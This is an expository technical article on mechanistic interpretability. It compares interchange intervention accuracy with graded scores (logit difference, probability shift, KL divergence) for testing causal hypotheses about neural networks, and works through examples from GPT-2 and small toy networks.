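# Interchange Intervention Accuracy and Graded Effect Scores: Logit Difference, Probability Shift and KL Divergence

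## Swapping internal states to test a hypothesized variable

In an interchange intervention, researchers run a neural network on one input while setting part of its internal state to the value that part takes on another input, and they observe how the output changes. The technique is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations. Networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well because, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, an experimenter can measure and overwrite any quantity inside a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

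Suppose someone claims that a network computes a particular quantity on its way to an answer. The claim implies a definite output for every swap of internal states. The experimenter can score the network against these predictions by counting the swaps whose output matches exactly or by measuring how far each swap moved the output. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about whether the claim holds up.

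### From internal state to answer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score for every token that could come next. It builds up a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Some of the additions come from attention heads, which move information between positions. An "internal state" can be the residual stream at one layer and one position, the output of a single attention head, or some part of either.

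After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. The result is one raw score per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The top answer is the token with the highest logit, and it can stay the same even when the lower logits change a lot.

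Indirect object identification (IOI), a much-studied task, shows how logit difference, accuracy and probability can differ. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name ranked above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. Its probability averaged only 49 percent, however, because much of the remaining probability went to tokens other than the two names.

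This means "Mary" can score higher than "John" and still lower than some third token. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) let GPT-2 small answer with any token on their own set of IOI sentences, and its top answer was correct 92 percent of the time.

### A causal model of the task

Wang and colleagues describe a simple procedure that solves IOI: find all the names so far, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. A causal model represents such a procedure as a set of variables, each computed from others by a fixed rule. One intermediate variable is enough here. It records whether the first or second name in the first clause is repeated later, and the final step outputs the other name. In the sentence about the milk, John is the second name and is repeated, so the variable takes the value "second" and the final step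 outputs the first name, Mary.

Other causal models solve the task equally well. For example, the intermediate variable could hold the repeated name, "John", and the final step could output the other name in the first clause. The two models always agree on ordinary sentences, so we can't tell from the network's answers to those sentences which model, if either, describes what happens inside it. An intervention can show this, because the two models respond differently when we overwrite the variable.

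### One swap, step by step

An interchange intervention needs two inputs. The network runs on the base input, here the sentence about Mary and John. The source input, here "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a bottle of milk to", supplies the replacement state. The experiment happens twice, once in the causal model and once in the network.

1. Run the causal model on the source input and record the variable. Alice is the first name and Alice comes back, so the value is "first".
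2. Run the causal model on the base input, but overwrite the variable's own value, "second", with "first". The final step now outputs the name that is not first in the base sentence, which is John. This is the counterfactual answer.
3. Run the network on the source input and save its internal state at the place where the hypothesis locates the variable, for instance the residual stream at the final "to" in some middle layer.
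4. Run the network on the base input. When the computation reaches that place, replace the state with the saved one and let the remaining layers run as usual.
5. Compare the network's output with the counterfactual answer.

The correct answer is Mary for the base sentence and Bob for the source sentence, so an output of John after the swap is good evidence that the swapped state carries a position. If the state had carried the finished answer, the swap would have produced Bob. The choice of source input determines how much a swap can reveal, as the following cases show for the same base sentence.

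| Source input | Repeated name | Output if the place carries the position | Output if the place carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | first | John | John |
| Alice and Bob … Alice gave | first | John | Bob |
| Alice and Bob … Bob gave | second | Mary | Alice |

The first source cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. The third is a useful control because, under the position hypothesis, the swap should not change the answer. Mueller and colleagues use the same reasoning in their multiple-choice tests. Some of their source questions change both the position of the correct option and the letters that label the options, so swapping the position should produce a different output from swapping the answer. They also discard every pair in which the network gets either input wrong, since a failed swap would then be hard to interpret.

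An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab gives the simpler example of a network that adds three numbers, in which a hypothesized variable holds the sum of the first two. The base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. Replacing the base's partial sum of 4 with the source's 9 should make the network output 14, which neither input would produce by itself.

One swap is weak evidence, so experimenters repeat the procedure over many pairs of inputs. If the network matched the causal model on every pair, the causal model would be a faithful simplification of the network, at least for those inputs. Networks trained on complex tasks seldom match it on every pair, so experimenters usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the counterfactual answer. *PLOT* (2026) adds that what counts as agreement depends on the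 task.

### Two uses of the same operation

Besides testing whether a place in the network carries a stated variable, researchers use the swap to ask how much a part of the network matters to some behaviour, without claiming what that part represents. They usually call this second use "activation patching", but many papers treat that term and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. Geiger and colleagues propose keeping "interchange intervention" for swaps between inputs and using "activation patch" for any overwriting of a hidden vector, including with zeros or noise.

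*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the second use as three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, such as the sentence about the milk. The second uses a corrupted prompt. In the paper's IOI experiments, the second "John" becomes "Mary", which flips the right answer. The third run repeats the corrupted prompt with one component restored to its clean value. Zhang and Nanda did this for the attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, averaging over 500 prompts, and flagged heads whose effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. This identifies which heads matter but not what information they carry.

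Patching can also insert corrupted states into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that restoring a clean state tests whether a part is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the part is necessary to keep it. The two tests can give different results when either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, because corrupting only one of them then has no effect.

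Researchers usually score the two uses differently. When they test a variable, they have a predicted answer, so they naturally check whether the network gives it. Patching one attention head out of 144 rarely changes the top answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that the patched output typically lies between the model's outputs for the two prompts. Researchers who patch have therefore mostly measured the size of the effect, using the change in the answer's probability, the change in the logit difference between two answers, or the KL divergence, which compares whole output distributions.

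Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has two tracks that follow this division. One track is for methods that find circuits, the sets of components responsible for a behaviour, and scores them by how much of the full model's logit difference a circuit preserves. The other is for methods that locate variables, which it scores by IIA on every task except one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that kept both tracks. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) still reports IIA when comparing a new method with the benchmark's published results for locating variables.

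IOI is the exception in the benchmark. Its causal model predicts the logit difference between the two names, and the score is the squared error between the predicted difference and the network's.

Studies that search for a variable usually score by accuracy, and studies that prune circuits usually use graded scores, but there are recent exceptions to both. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) searches for a variable but scores by odds, weighing the gain in probability of the source's label against the loss for the base's. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) prunes connections from a network for as long as accuracy on the task stays within a tolerance. It also uses KL divergence, because accuracy alone cannot show whether the pruned network reproduces the original's output.

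### When the variable is a direction

A network may store "first or second" along a direction in the vector, spread over many neurons that also serve other purposes. Swapping the whole vector would then replace unrelated information too, while swapping any single neuron would replace only part of the variable.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns which directions to swap. For a single direction $a$ of length one, with base vector $b$ and source vector $s$, the new state is

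$$b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

so the base vector keeps everything except its component along $a$, which now comes from the source. The network's weights stay fixed. The search adjusts only the direction, by gradient descent, until the outputs after the swap come as close as possible to the counterfactual answers. It needs a good deal to work with, namely a causal model and a set of base and source inputs whose counterfactual answers the model supplies.

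DAS also uses both kinds of score. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so the search minimizes a graded loss on the output probabilities. Researchers then usually report the result as a count of exact matches.

A toy network from the same paper shows why the direction matters. It has two hidden units and computes whether two inputs are both true, with an output above zero meaning "true". Its weights mix each input into both hidden units, like a 20-degree rotation. The base input (false, true) gives an output of −1.20. If the first hidden unit held the first input, swapping in its value from the source input (true, true) should change the answer to "true". Instead, the output rises only to −0.26, which still means "false". Undoing the rotation and swapping along the first of the new axes gives 0.08, which means "true".

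### Swaps that fall short

The failed swap in the toy network moved the output more than three quarters of the way to the threshold, but a count of exact matches scores it the same as a swap that did nothing. That seems too harsh, since the first hidden unit holds most of the first input, with some of the second mixed in.

Wang and colleagues found similar results in a language model, GPT-2 small. They took four attention heads that pass on information about the repeated name and replaced their outputs with the heads' outputs on altered sentences. When the alteration reversed only the position of the repeated name, the average logit difference in favour of the right name fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average. Reversing only the name's identity lowered the difference to 1.77, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16.

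The middle result is hard to score. Under the hypothesis that these heads carry the repeated name's identity, the counterfactual answer is John, but on average Mary still leads by odds of about 6 to 1. The experimenter could record no effect, because the top name has not changed, or half an effect, because half of Mary's lead has gone. A third option is about a quarter, because the output moved about a quarter of the way toward the value it reaches when both signals are reversed.

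## Interchange intervention accuracy: counting exact matches

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the average score over swaps, where a swap scores 1 if the network's output equals the counterfactual answer and 0 otherwise.

### The formula

Take a set $D$ of pairs, each with a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbb{1}\Big[\kappa\big(N_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)\big)=H_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\Big]$$

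- $N$ is the network and $Z$ is the place where the hypothesis locates the variable. $Z(s)$ is the state at that place when the network runs on the source, so $N_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)$ is the network's output on the base after the swap.
- $H$ is the causal model, $V$ is the hypothesized variable and $V(s)$ is its value on the source, so $H_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)$ is the counterfactual answer.
- $\kappa$ converts the network's output into the kind of answer the causal model gives, usually by picking the option with the highest logit.
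- $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they don't, and $|D|$ is the number of pairs.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the score and averaged it over every possible pair of inputs. When a pair uses the same input as base and source, the swap changes nothing, so IIA on those pairs is the network's ordinary accuracy on the task.

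The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs. In their 2025 theory paper, Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and decides whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 base and source pairs, and 531,441 combinations when two variables take their values from two different sources. They could check every combination for that network, but for a language model researchers usually sample pairs at random, which adds sampling error to the score.

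### Thirty-two swaps in a small network

The 2022 paper illustrates the count with a network small enough to check by hand. Like the earlier toy network, it outputs "true" only if both inputs are true. The causal model has two variables, one for each input, and outputs "true" when both variables are true. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, the network computes

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2,\qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.50x_2,\qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

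and an output above zero means "true".

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

All four answers are correct. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ holds the first input and $h_2$ holds the second. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and each pair allows one swap per variable, which gives 32 swaps.

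If the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, false), swapping $h_1$ makes the first variable true in the causal model and leaves the second true, so the counterfactual answer is "true". The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.50 from the base, subtracts 1 and gets −0.05, which means "false", so the swap fails.

Two more swaps of $h_1$ fail. With base (false, true) and source (true, true) the sum is 0.50 + 0.50 − 1 = 0, and with base (true, true) and source (true, false) it is 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0. Only an output above zero counts as "true", so both count as "false" where the causal model predicts "true". Three swaps of $h_2$ fail in the same way, with the same outputs. That leaves 26 matches out of 32, or 81.25 percent.

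The failures all occur because the network exceeds its threshold by only 0.05 on (true, true) and needs the small contribution that each hidden unit takes from the "wrong" input. Swapping one unit can remove one or both of these contributions.

The score of 81.25 percent is only 6.25 points higher than swaps with no effect would get. Those would score 75 percent, because the counterfactual answer is the same as the base answer in 24 of the 32 cases. The network matches the counterfactual answer on four of the eight swaps that should change the answer. It gets every change from "true" to "false" right and every change from "false" to "true" wrong.

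IIA also depends on the rule for ties. Four of the six failures are exact ties at zero. If zero counted as "true", the network's four ordinary answers would stay the same and IIA would rise to 30 out of 32, or 93.75 percent.

Geiger and colleagues used this network to show that training can repair such failures. They trained it on a single swap, with the counterfactual answer as the target. IIA rose to 100 percent, and no parameter changed by more than 0.052.

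### Accuracy as an average distance

Exact matching is one way to measure how far a causal model is from a network. The theory behind it starts from an all-or-nothing relation called exact abstraction, which holds between a simple model and a detailed one. Suppose we intervene on the detailed model, run it, and summarize the outcome in the simple model's terms. The simple model is an exact abstraction of the detailed one if translating the intervention into those terms and running the simple model always gives the same result.

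In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue that simple scientific models rarely match detailed ones exactly. Their example is El Niño, a periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. A detailed model of it contains maps of wind speed and sea temperature, while a simple model has a single variable for each. The simple model's predictions only approximate the real outcomes, but they are still informative. Similarly, the ideal gas law is useful although no real gas obeys it perfectly.

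They therefore assign a distance to each pair of outcomes and offer several ways to combine the distances:

- Take the largest distance over all interventions and all background conditions. If it is at most $\alpha$, the simple model's predictions never miss by more than $\alpha$.
- Take the expected distance over background conditions, and then the worst intervention.
- Take the probability that the distance reaches some threshold $\beta$, again for the worst intervention. This suits people who worry about serious errors and can live with small ones.

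Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of distance open because it depends on what the researcher cares about. A researcher who doesn't care about a variable can give errors in it zero weight.

Geiger and colleagues adapt this in their 2025 paper. Their general measure combines a function that scores how similar or distant two outcomes are, a probability distribution over the interventions, and a statistic such as the mean or the maximum. IIA is the mean when a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0. If the function measures distance instead, a match scores 0 and a mismatch scores 1, so the mean is 1 − IIA. Logit difference, probability difference and KL divergence fit the same scheme with different functions.

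In one example, Geiger and colleagues compare exact addition with a model that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 17 + 25, the exact sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, while the simple model gives 30. The two results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits. The average absolute difference is 4.5, the largest is 10, and the exact-match score is 55 percent. If every mismatch were off by 1,000 instead of 10, the exact-match score would still be 55 percent.

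The results of the same 32 swaps in the small network also depend on the distance we use. With the match-or-mismatch distance, the average is 0.1875 and the worst case is 1. The worst case under this distance is 1 whenever any swap fails, so it only shows whether the abstraction is exact. If we instead measure how far each output lies on the wrong side of zero, the average is about 0.003 and the worst case is 0.05, which makes the network look almost perfect.

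### The case for exact matching

For its proponents, exact matching follows from what a causal claim is. Geiger and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that having a particular causal structure means satisfying a set of statements about what would happen under interventions. Each swap tests one such statement. The causal model of the small network predicts "true" or "false", and it makes no prediction about whether the output should be 0.05 or 0.5. A graded score would have to bring in a target that the hypothesis does not supply. (The causal model of IOI in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which does predict a number, is an exception.)

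The score is also bounded between 0 and 1. A score of 100 percent over all pairs means that the causal model predicts the result of every swap. Below that, Geiger and colleagues say, a higher score gives us more reason to trust conclusions about the network that we draw from the causal model. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) says that a score of 100 percent would show that they had found a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". They don't treat a low score as proof that the structure is missing, because the search may overlook a variable that the network stores in a highly non-linear way, or nobody may have thought of the right causal model. When researchers test only a sample of the pairs, even a perfect score covers only the swaps they tested.

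The retrained network matches the causal model on all 32 swaps, but its training loss, a graded measure, is still above zero. Geiger and colleagues count this in the method's favour because they don't expect such losses to reach zero in general. A rule that required zero loss would reject a network that gives every predicted answer.

I think the retraining is evidence for both sides, though. A tiny change to the weights moved the score by almost 19 points because so many outputs sat on or just below the threshold. An equally small change in a network whose outputs lie far from the threshold would leave IIA unchanged. The 2025 paper is accordingly less committed to one score, and holds that the right measure of faithfulness depends on the use. For safety reasons, it says, some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful explanation while others do not.

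### Which answers compete

Several decisions go into an IIA figure and are invisible in it. One is the set of answers among which $\kappa$ picks the winner. Consider five swaps in the IOI task, with invented probabilities:

| Swap | Counterfactual name | Base name | Likeliest other token | Match over whole vocabulary | Match between the two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.10 | yes | yes |
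| 2 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.35 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.28 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.11 | yes | yes |

IIA is 40 percent if the counterfactual name has to score higher than every other token and 80 percent if it only has to score higher than the other name. Comparing only the two names is defensible if the hypothesis is only about which one the network scores higher, but it makes success easier, since random guessing would be right half the time.

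*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read values off bar charts, compares four candidate values. It swaps in states from charts with a different bar geometry, a different scale or both, and counts a swap as a success only if the predicted value scores strictly higher than the other three, so ties are misses. Some values take several tokens to write, so each candidate's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The paper notes that this is not accuracy in free generation, where the model could write anything.

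### Chance and the ceiling

The chance score also depends on how many swaps should change the answer. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) builds its pairs so that the counterfactual answer always differs from the original, and reports the share of answers that flip. Swaps with no effect therefore score 0, compared with 75 percent in the small network.

A test with only such pairs cannot catch a swap that changes too much. Mueller and colleagues include a test in which models complete sentences about cities, such as "Paris is on the continent of". Swapping the city's continent should change the answer to that prompt but not the answer to a question about the city's language. They balance the prompts so that half the swaps should change the answer. Replacing the whole vector then scores poorly, averaging between 45 and 53 percent across layers, because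 it carries over every attribute.

Their addition test uses a different mix of pairs. The hypothesized variable records whether the last digits add up to ten or more, so that the network must carry a one. Half of the pairs are random, and swapping the variable should change the answer in about half of those. In the other half of the test, the answer should always change. A swap with no effect would therefore match only about a quarter of the predictions. Mueller and colleagues judge the Gemma 2 results, which average around 30 percent, to be at chance. On a yes-or-no task, 30 percent would be far below chance.

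A network that makes mistakes on ordinary inputs will usually also make some after a swap. Wu and colleagues tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023, on judging whether a price fell between two bounds. It was right 85 percent of the time, which they treat as a rough ceiling for IIA. To estimate chance accuracy, they swapped along random directions instead of learned ones and got about 0.50 or 0.60 depending on the causal model, because these models differ in how often a swap should flip the label.

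These reference points change how the scores compare. A causal model that checks the lower and upper bounds separately reached an IIA of 0.86, and one that stores the whole price bracket as a single variable reached 0.72. If we put chance at 0 and the model's accuracy at 1, as Wu and colleagues do to colour their heatmaps, the first becomes

$$\frac{0.86-0.50}{0.85-0.50}\approx 1.03$$

and the second (0.72 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.60), or about 0.48. A gap of 14 points turns into a gap between full success and half of it. The value above 1 is no slip, as a swap can occasionally put the network in a better state than it reached by itself.

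### Dropping the items the network gets wrong

Mueller and colleagues discard pairs the network gets wrong. They also leave out any combination of model and task with accuracy below 75 percent, as does *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Both do so because a causal model that always solves the task will disagree with a network that doesn't, even if the network uses the hypothesized variable.

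For Alpaca this made little difference. The two-bound model's IIA was 0.86 on all items and 0.88 on the items Alpaca got right. It was still 0.71 on 1,000 items that Alpaca got wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network processes these items with the same mechanism and narrowly misses the right answer.

Dropping the items the network gets wrong narrows the claim, however, because the score then describes the network only where it succeeds. The alternative is a causal model that also predicts the mistakes. Such a model could reach 100 percent on a network that is often wrong. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension of their benchmark.

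### One variable or several

When a causal model has several variables, the experimenter can swap them one at a time or together, with a separate source for each. If both hidden units in the small network come from the same source, the network gives its ordinary answer to that source, so all 16 pairs match. This perfect score does not show which unit holds which input. If the units come from two different sources, the score drops back to 81.25 percent.

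Adding variables to the hypothesis can raise or lower the accuracy a search reaches. For Alpaca, a causal model with only the lower-bound check reached 90 percent, while the model with both checks reached 86 percent. In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on a task like the one with pairs of shapes. With 16 hidden units and eight allotted to each variable, the causal model with both equality relations reached 100 percent, and the one with only the first relation reached 90 percent.

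### The best layer or the average

Researchers also choose which of many scores to report. Wu and colleagues tried several layers and token positions, and their headline figures are the highest IIA among them, from the best of three training runs. Mueller and colleagues report both the best layer and the average over layers, which can differ widely. In the multiple-choice task, for the variable that holds the position of the correct option, DAS on Gemma 2 averaged 77 percent and reached 93 percent at its best layer. Swapping the whole vector averaged 44 percent and reached 77 percent at its best layer.

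## Logit difference, probability shift and KL divergence

Logit difference, probability shift and KL divergence all start from the same logits, so one swap is enough to show how they differ.

This example returns to the sentence about the milk, with a source input that should change the answer from Mary to John. To keep the arithmetic short, it uses invented logits and a vocabulary of only three tokens. The swap changes the logits as follows.

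| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 5.5 | 4.0 | 96.0% | 70.5% |
| John | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.9% | 25.9% |
| them | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1% | 3.5% |

The logit of "them" stays the same, but its probability triples because probabilities sum to 1 and Mary's has fallen. Mary is still the top answer, so the swap scores 0 in IIA. It would also score 0 if only the two names were compared.

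### Logit difference

For two answers $a$ and $b$ with logits $z_a$ and $z_b$,

$$\mathrm{LD}(a,b)=z_a-z_b=\ln\frac{P_a}{P_b}$$

The swap reduces the logit difference between Mary and John from 3.5 to 1.0, so the odds of Mary over John fall from about 33 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. The margin is the counterfactual answer's logit minus the original answer's logit after the swap, which here is −1.0. When only two answers compete, a swap counts as a match exactly when its margin is positive.

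A drop of 2.5 means more for a network that started with a lead of 3.5 than for one that started with a lead of 10. Fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) therefore divides by the original lead:

$$\mathrm{FLDD}=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{before}}}=\frac{3.5-1.0}{3.5}\approx 71\%$$

An FLDD of 0 means that the swap did not change Mary's lead over John, and 100 percent means that it produced a tie. At 200 percent, John leads by as much as Mary did before the swap. A score of 71 percent still leaves Mary ahead, though it can sound as if the swap mostly worked. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, scored swaps in GPT-2 small this way, and other researchers later disputed their interpretation of the results.

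In Wang and colleagues' experiment with four attention heads, reversing the identity of the repeated name gave an FLDD of 50 percent, and reversing its position gave 128 percent.

Logit difference depends only on the two tokens in the formula. If the swap had also raised the logit of "them" from 1.0 to 5.0, the logit difference would still be 1.0 and FLDD would still be 71 percent. But "them" would be the top answer, and John's probability would be 9 percent instead of 26 percent.

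Logit difference doesn't change when both answers' logits rise equally, which is useful for many purposes. Zhang and Nanda describe a hypothetical attention head that raises the logits of all names. The head helps the network answer with a name but doesn't help it choose between Mary and John, so it isn't part of the mechanism that solves IOI. It would increase the probability of Mary without changing the logit difference.

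### Why Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most

Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to calculate several scores, since this takes almost no compute compared with running the network, and to treat agreement between them as stronger evidence than any single score. They trust logit difference most when the scores disagree.

One reason to use the logit difference is that it is almost a linear function of the residual stream. It is not exactly linear because the network rescales the residual stream before computing the logits. A researcher can therefore measure each component's direct contribution to the logit difference, and the contributions add up.

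Suppose a component lowers the logit of any repeated name by 1. In IOI it always adds 1 to the logit difference in Mary's favour, but its effect on her probability depends on what the other components contribute. If the two names are the only candidates and start out equally likely, the component raises Mary's probability from 50 to 73 percent. If her probability is already 98 percent, the same component raises it to 99.3. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the more natural unit because a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference but not a fixed number of percentage points. They note exceptions, such as when a component's output itself depends on the current logit difference.

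They also like that the score is specific, because the researcher chooses which answers to compare, and that it registers partial effects.

The logit difference can shrink because the counterfactual answer gained or because the base answer lost, which is a serious weakness for anyone testing a variable. A swap that only damages the network pushes its output toward uniform, at the expense of the answer that was ahead. In the worked example, a swap that left all three tokens with equal logits would bring the logit difference to 0 and FLDD to 100 percent, though John and "them" would each have a probability of 33 percent. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logits of the individual answers. In the worked swap, John's logit rose by 1.0 and Mary's fell by 1.5, so most of the change came from Mary's loss.

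They base their preference on an argument about how networks add things up and on their own experience with patching, and they present it as a personal judgement. The preference applies to exploring a network. For confirming a finished hypothesis, they expect the scores to agree and think accuracy can be a good fit, because whether the network gets the answer right is in some sense what the researcher wants to know.

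### Probability shift

The probability shift of an answer $a$ is

$$\Delta P(a)=P_{\text{after}}(a)-P_{\text{before}}(a)$$

John's probability rises by 23 percentage points and Mary's falls by 25, with the other 2 points going to "them". Unlike a logit difference, a probability depends on every logit in the vocabulary, so the shift in John's probability measures how much more often the network would produce "John" if it sampled its next word.

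The same change in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. Adding 2 to an answer's logit raises a probability of 0.2 percent to 1.5 percent, 30 percent to 76 percent, and 99 percent to 99.9 percent. Probability is most sensitive to the logit in the middle of its range and saturates at both ends. Heimersheim and Nanda show this in GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they patched later and later layers, a modest rise in logit difference around layer 17 produced a jump in probability, which soon levelled off.

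Log-probability saturates only near a probability of 1, not near 0. Adding 2 to the logit of a rare answer adds almost 2 to its log-probability, but the log-probability of an answer at 99 percent can rise by only about 0.01. Researchers often use the negative of the log-probability, which is the loss against that answer. In the worked swap, the loss against "John" falls from 3.54 to 1.35, a large improvement because "John" became about nine times as likely.

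Probability shift has missed real components because a probability cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small contains two attention heads that lower the logit of the correct name in IOI. When Zhang and Nanda restored heads on corrupted prompts, the original answer started at a probability of only 3 percent, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Their rule for flagging a harmful head required a drop of about 2.7 points. One of the two heads produced a drop of 2.2 points, so they did not detect it with probability shift, although they did with both logit difference and KL divergence.

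They then strengthened the corruption by replacing all the names with unrelated ones. The probability of the original answer fell to 0.05 percent, and the probability score missed both heads, but logit difference could still detect them. They argue more generally that probability cannot find components that make an answer less likely if the corruption has already brought that answer's probability close to zero.

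The same floor affects tests of a variable. In the worked example, John's probability starts at 2.9 percent, so even a swap that pushed the network strongly away from John could lower it by at most 2.9 points. That would look like no effect on a plot that runs up to 100 points.

Probability remains convenient when many tokens count as correct. In tests of subject–verb agreement, for instance, any plural verb is a good continuation of "The books on the table". A researcher can add the probabilities of all plural verbs and subtract those of all singular verbs. A sum of logits has no such clear meaning, because it is not the log odds of the group. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) follows the usual convention. It uses logit difference when the right and wrong answers are single tokens, as in IOI, and a difference in probabilities for its other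 tasks.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Zhang and Nanda's 2023 experiments on factual recall show how much this choice can affect a conclusion. They had GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, complete prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Meng and colleagues had argued in 2022 that such networks retrieve the fact in their middle layers, at the last token of the subject (here the end of "Eiffel Tower"). They located the retrieval in the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately.

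Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts. For each pair, they ran the network on a corrupted prompt, restored the clean MLP outputs in five adjacent layers at one token position, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. They repeated this for every position and every block of layers. To compare positions, they summed the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided by the same sum for its middle tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token matters more.

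| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With a replaced subject, the last token appears over four times as important as the middle ones when measured by probability, but almost equally important when measured by logit difference. With noise, the two scores rank the positions differently. The network, prompts and restored states were identical in each row, so these differences come only from the choice of score.

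The same pattern appeared for blocks of other sizes, and Zhang and Nanda also checked it on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They had no independent knowledge of where GPT-2 XL keeps its facts, so we can't tell from the experiment which ratio is closer to the truth. But it does show that the strength of a claim about location can depend on the score used. Zhang and Nanda recommend avoiding probability in general, mainly because of the hidden heads.

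### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far an output distribution $Q$ lies from a target distribution $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

KL divergence sums over the whole vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the target distribution. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order. The divergence from the output before the swap to the output after it is 0.22, and in the other direction it is 0.39.

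KL divergence doesn't show the direction of a change on its own either. If we measure the divergence from the original output, a swap that makes the network more certain of Mary scores above zero, just like one that moves it toward John.

To measure how much a part of the network matters, researchers can use the network's own output on the clean prompt as the target. Zhang and Nanda compute the KL divergence of the corrupted run from the clean run, then subtract the divergence of the patched run from the clean run. The difference is how much divergence the patch removed.

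*MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to prune connections from GPT-2 small, likewise compares the pruned network with the full one on the same input. It then rescales the divergence so that a perfect match scores 1 and a network with every connection cut scores 0.

Heimersheim and Nanda see a clear advantage in KL divergence because it penalizes deviations in either direction. Some components make the right answer less likely, so a researcher who finds half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may appear to have recovered the network's full performance. This mistake is harder to make with KL divergence, but the metric also responds to differences the researcher may not care about, such as the relative probabilities of two irrelevant words.

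A close match to the network's distribution also doesn't guarantee good performance on the task. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size from the same search method and found that the circuit with the better faithfulness score sometimes did worse on new prompts. In one setting, when the better-scoring circuit of a pair was the wrong choice, it performed 11.75 percentage points worse than the other on average.

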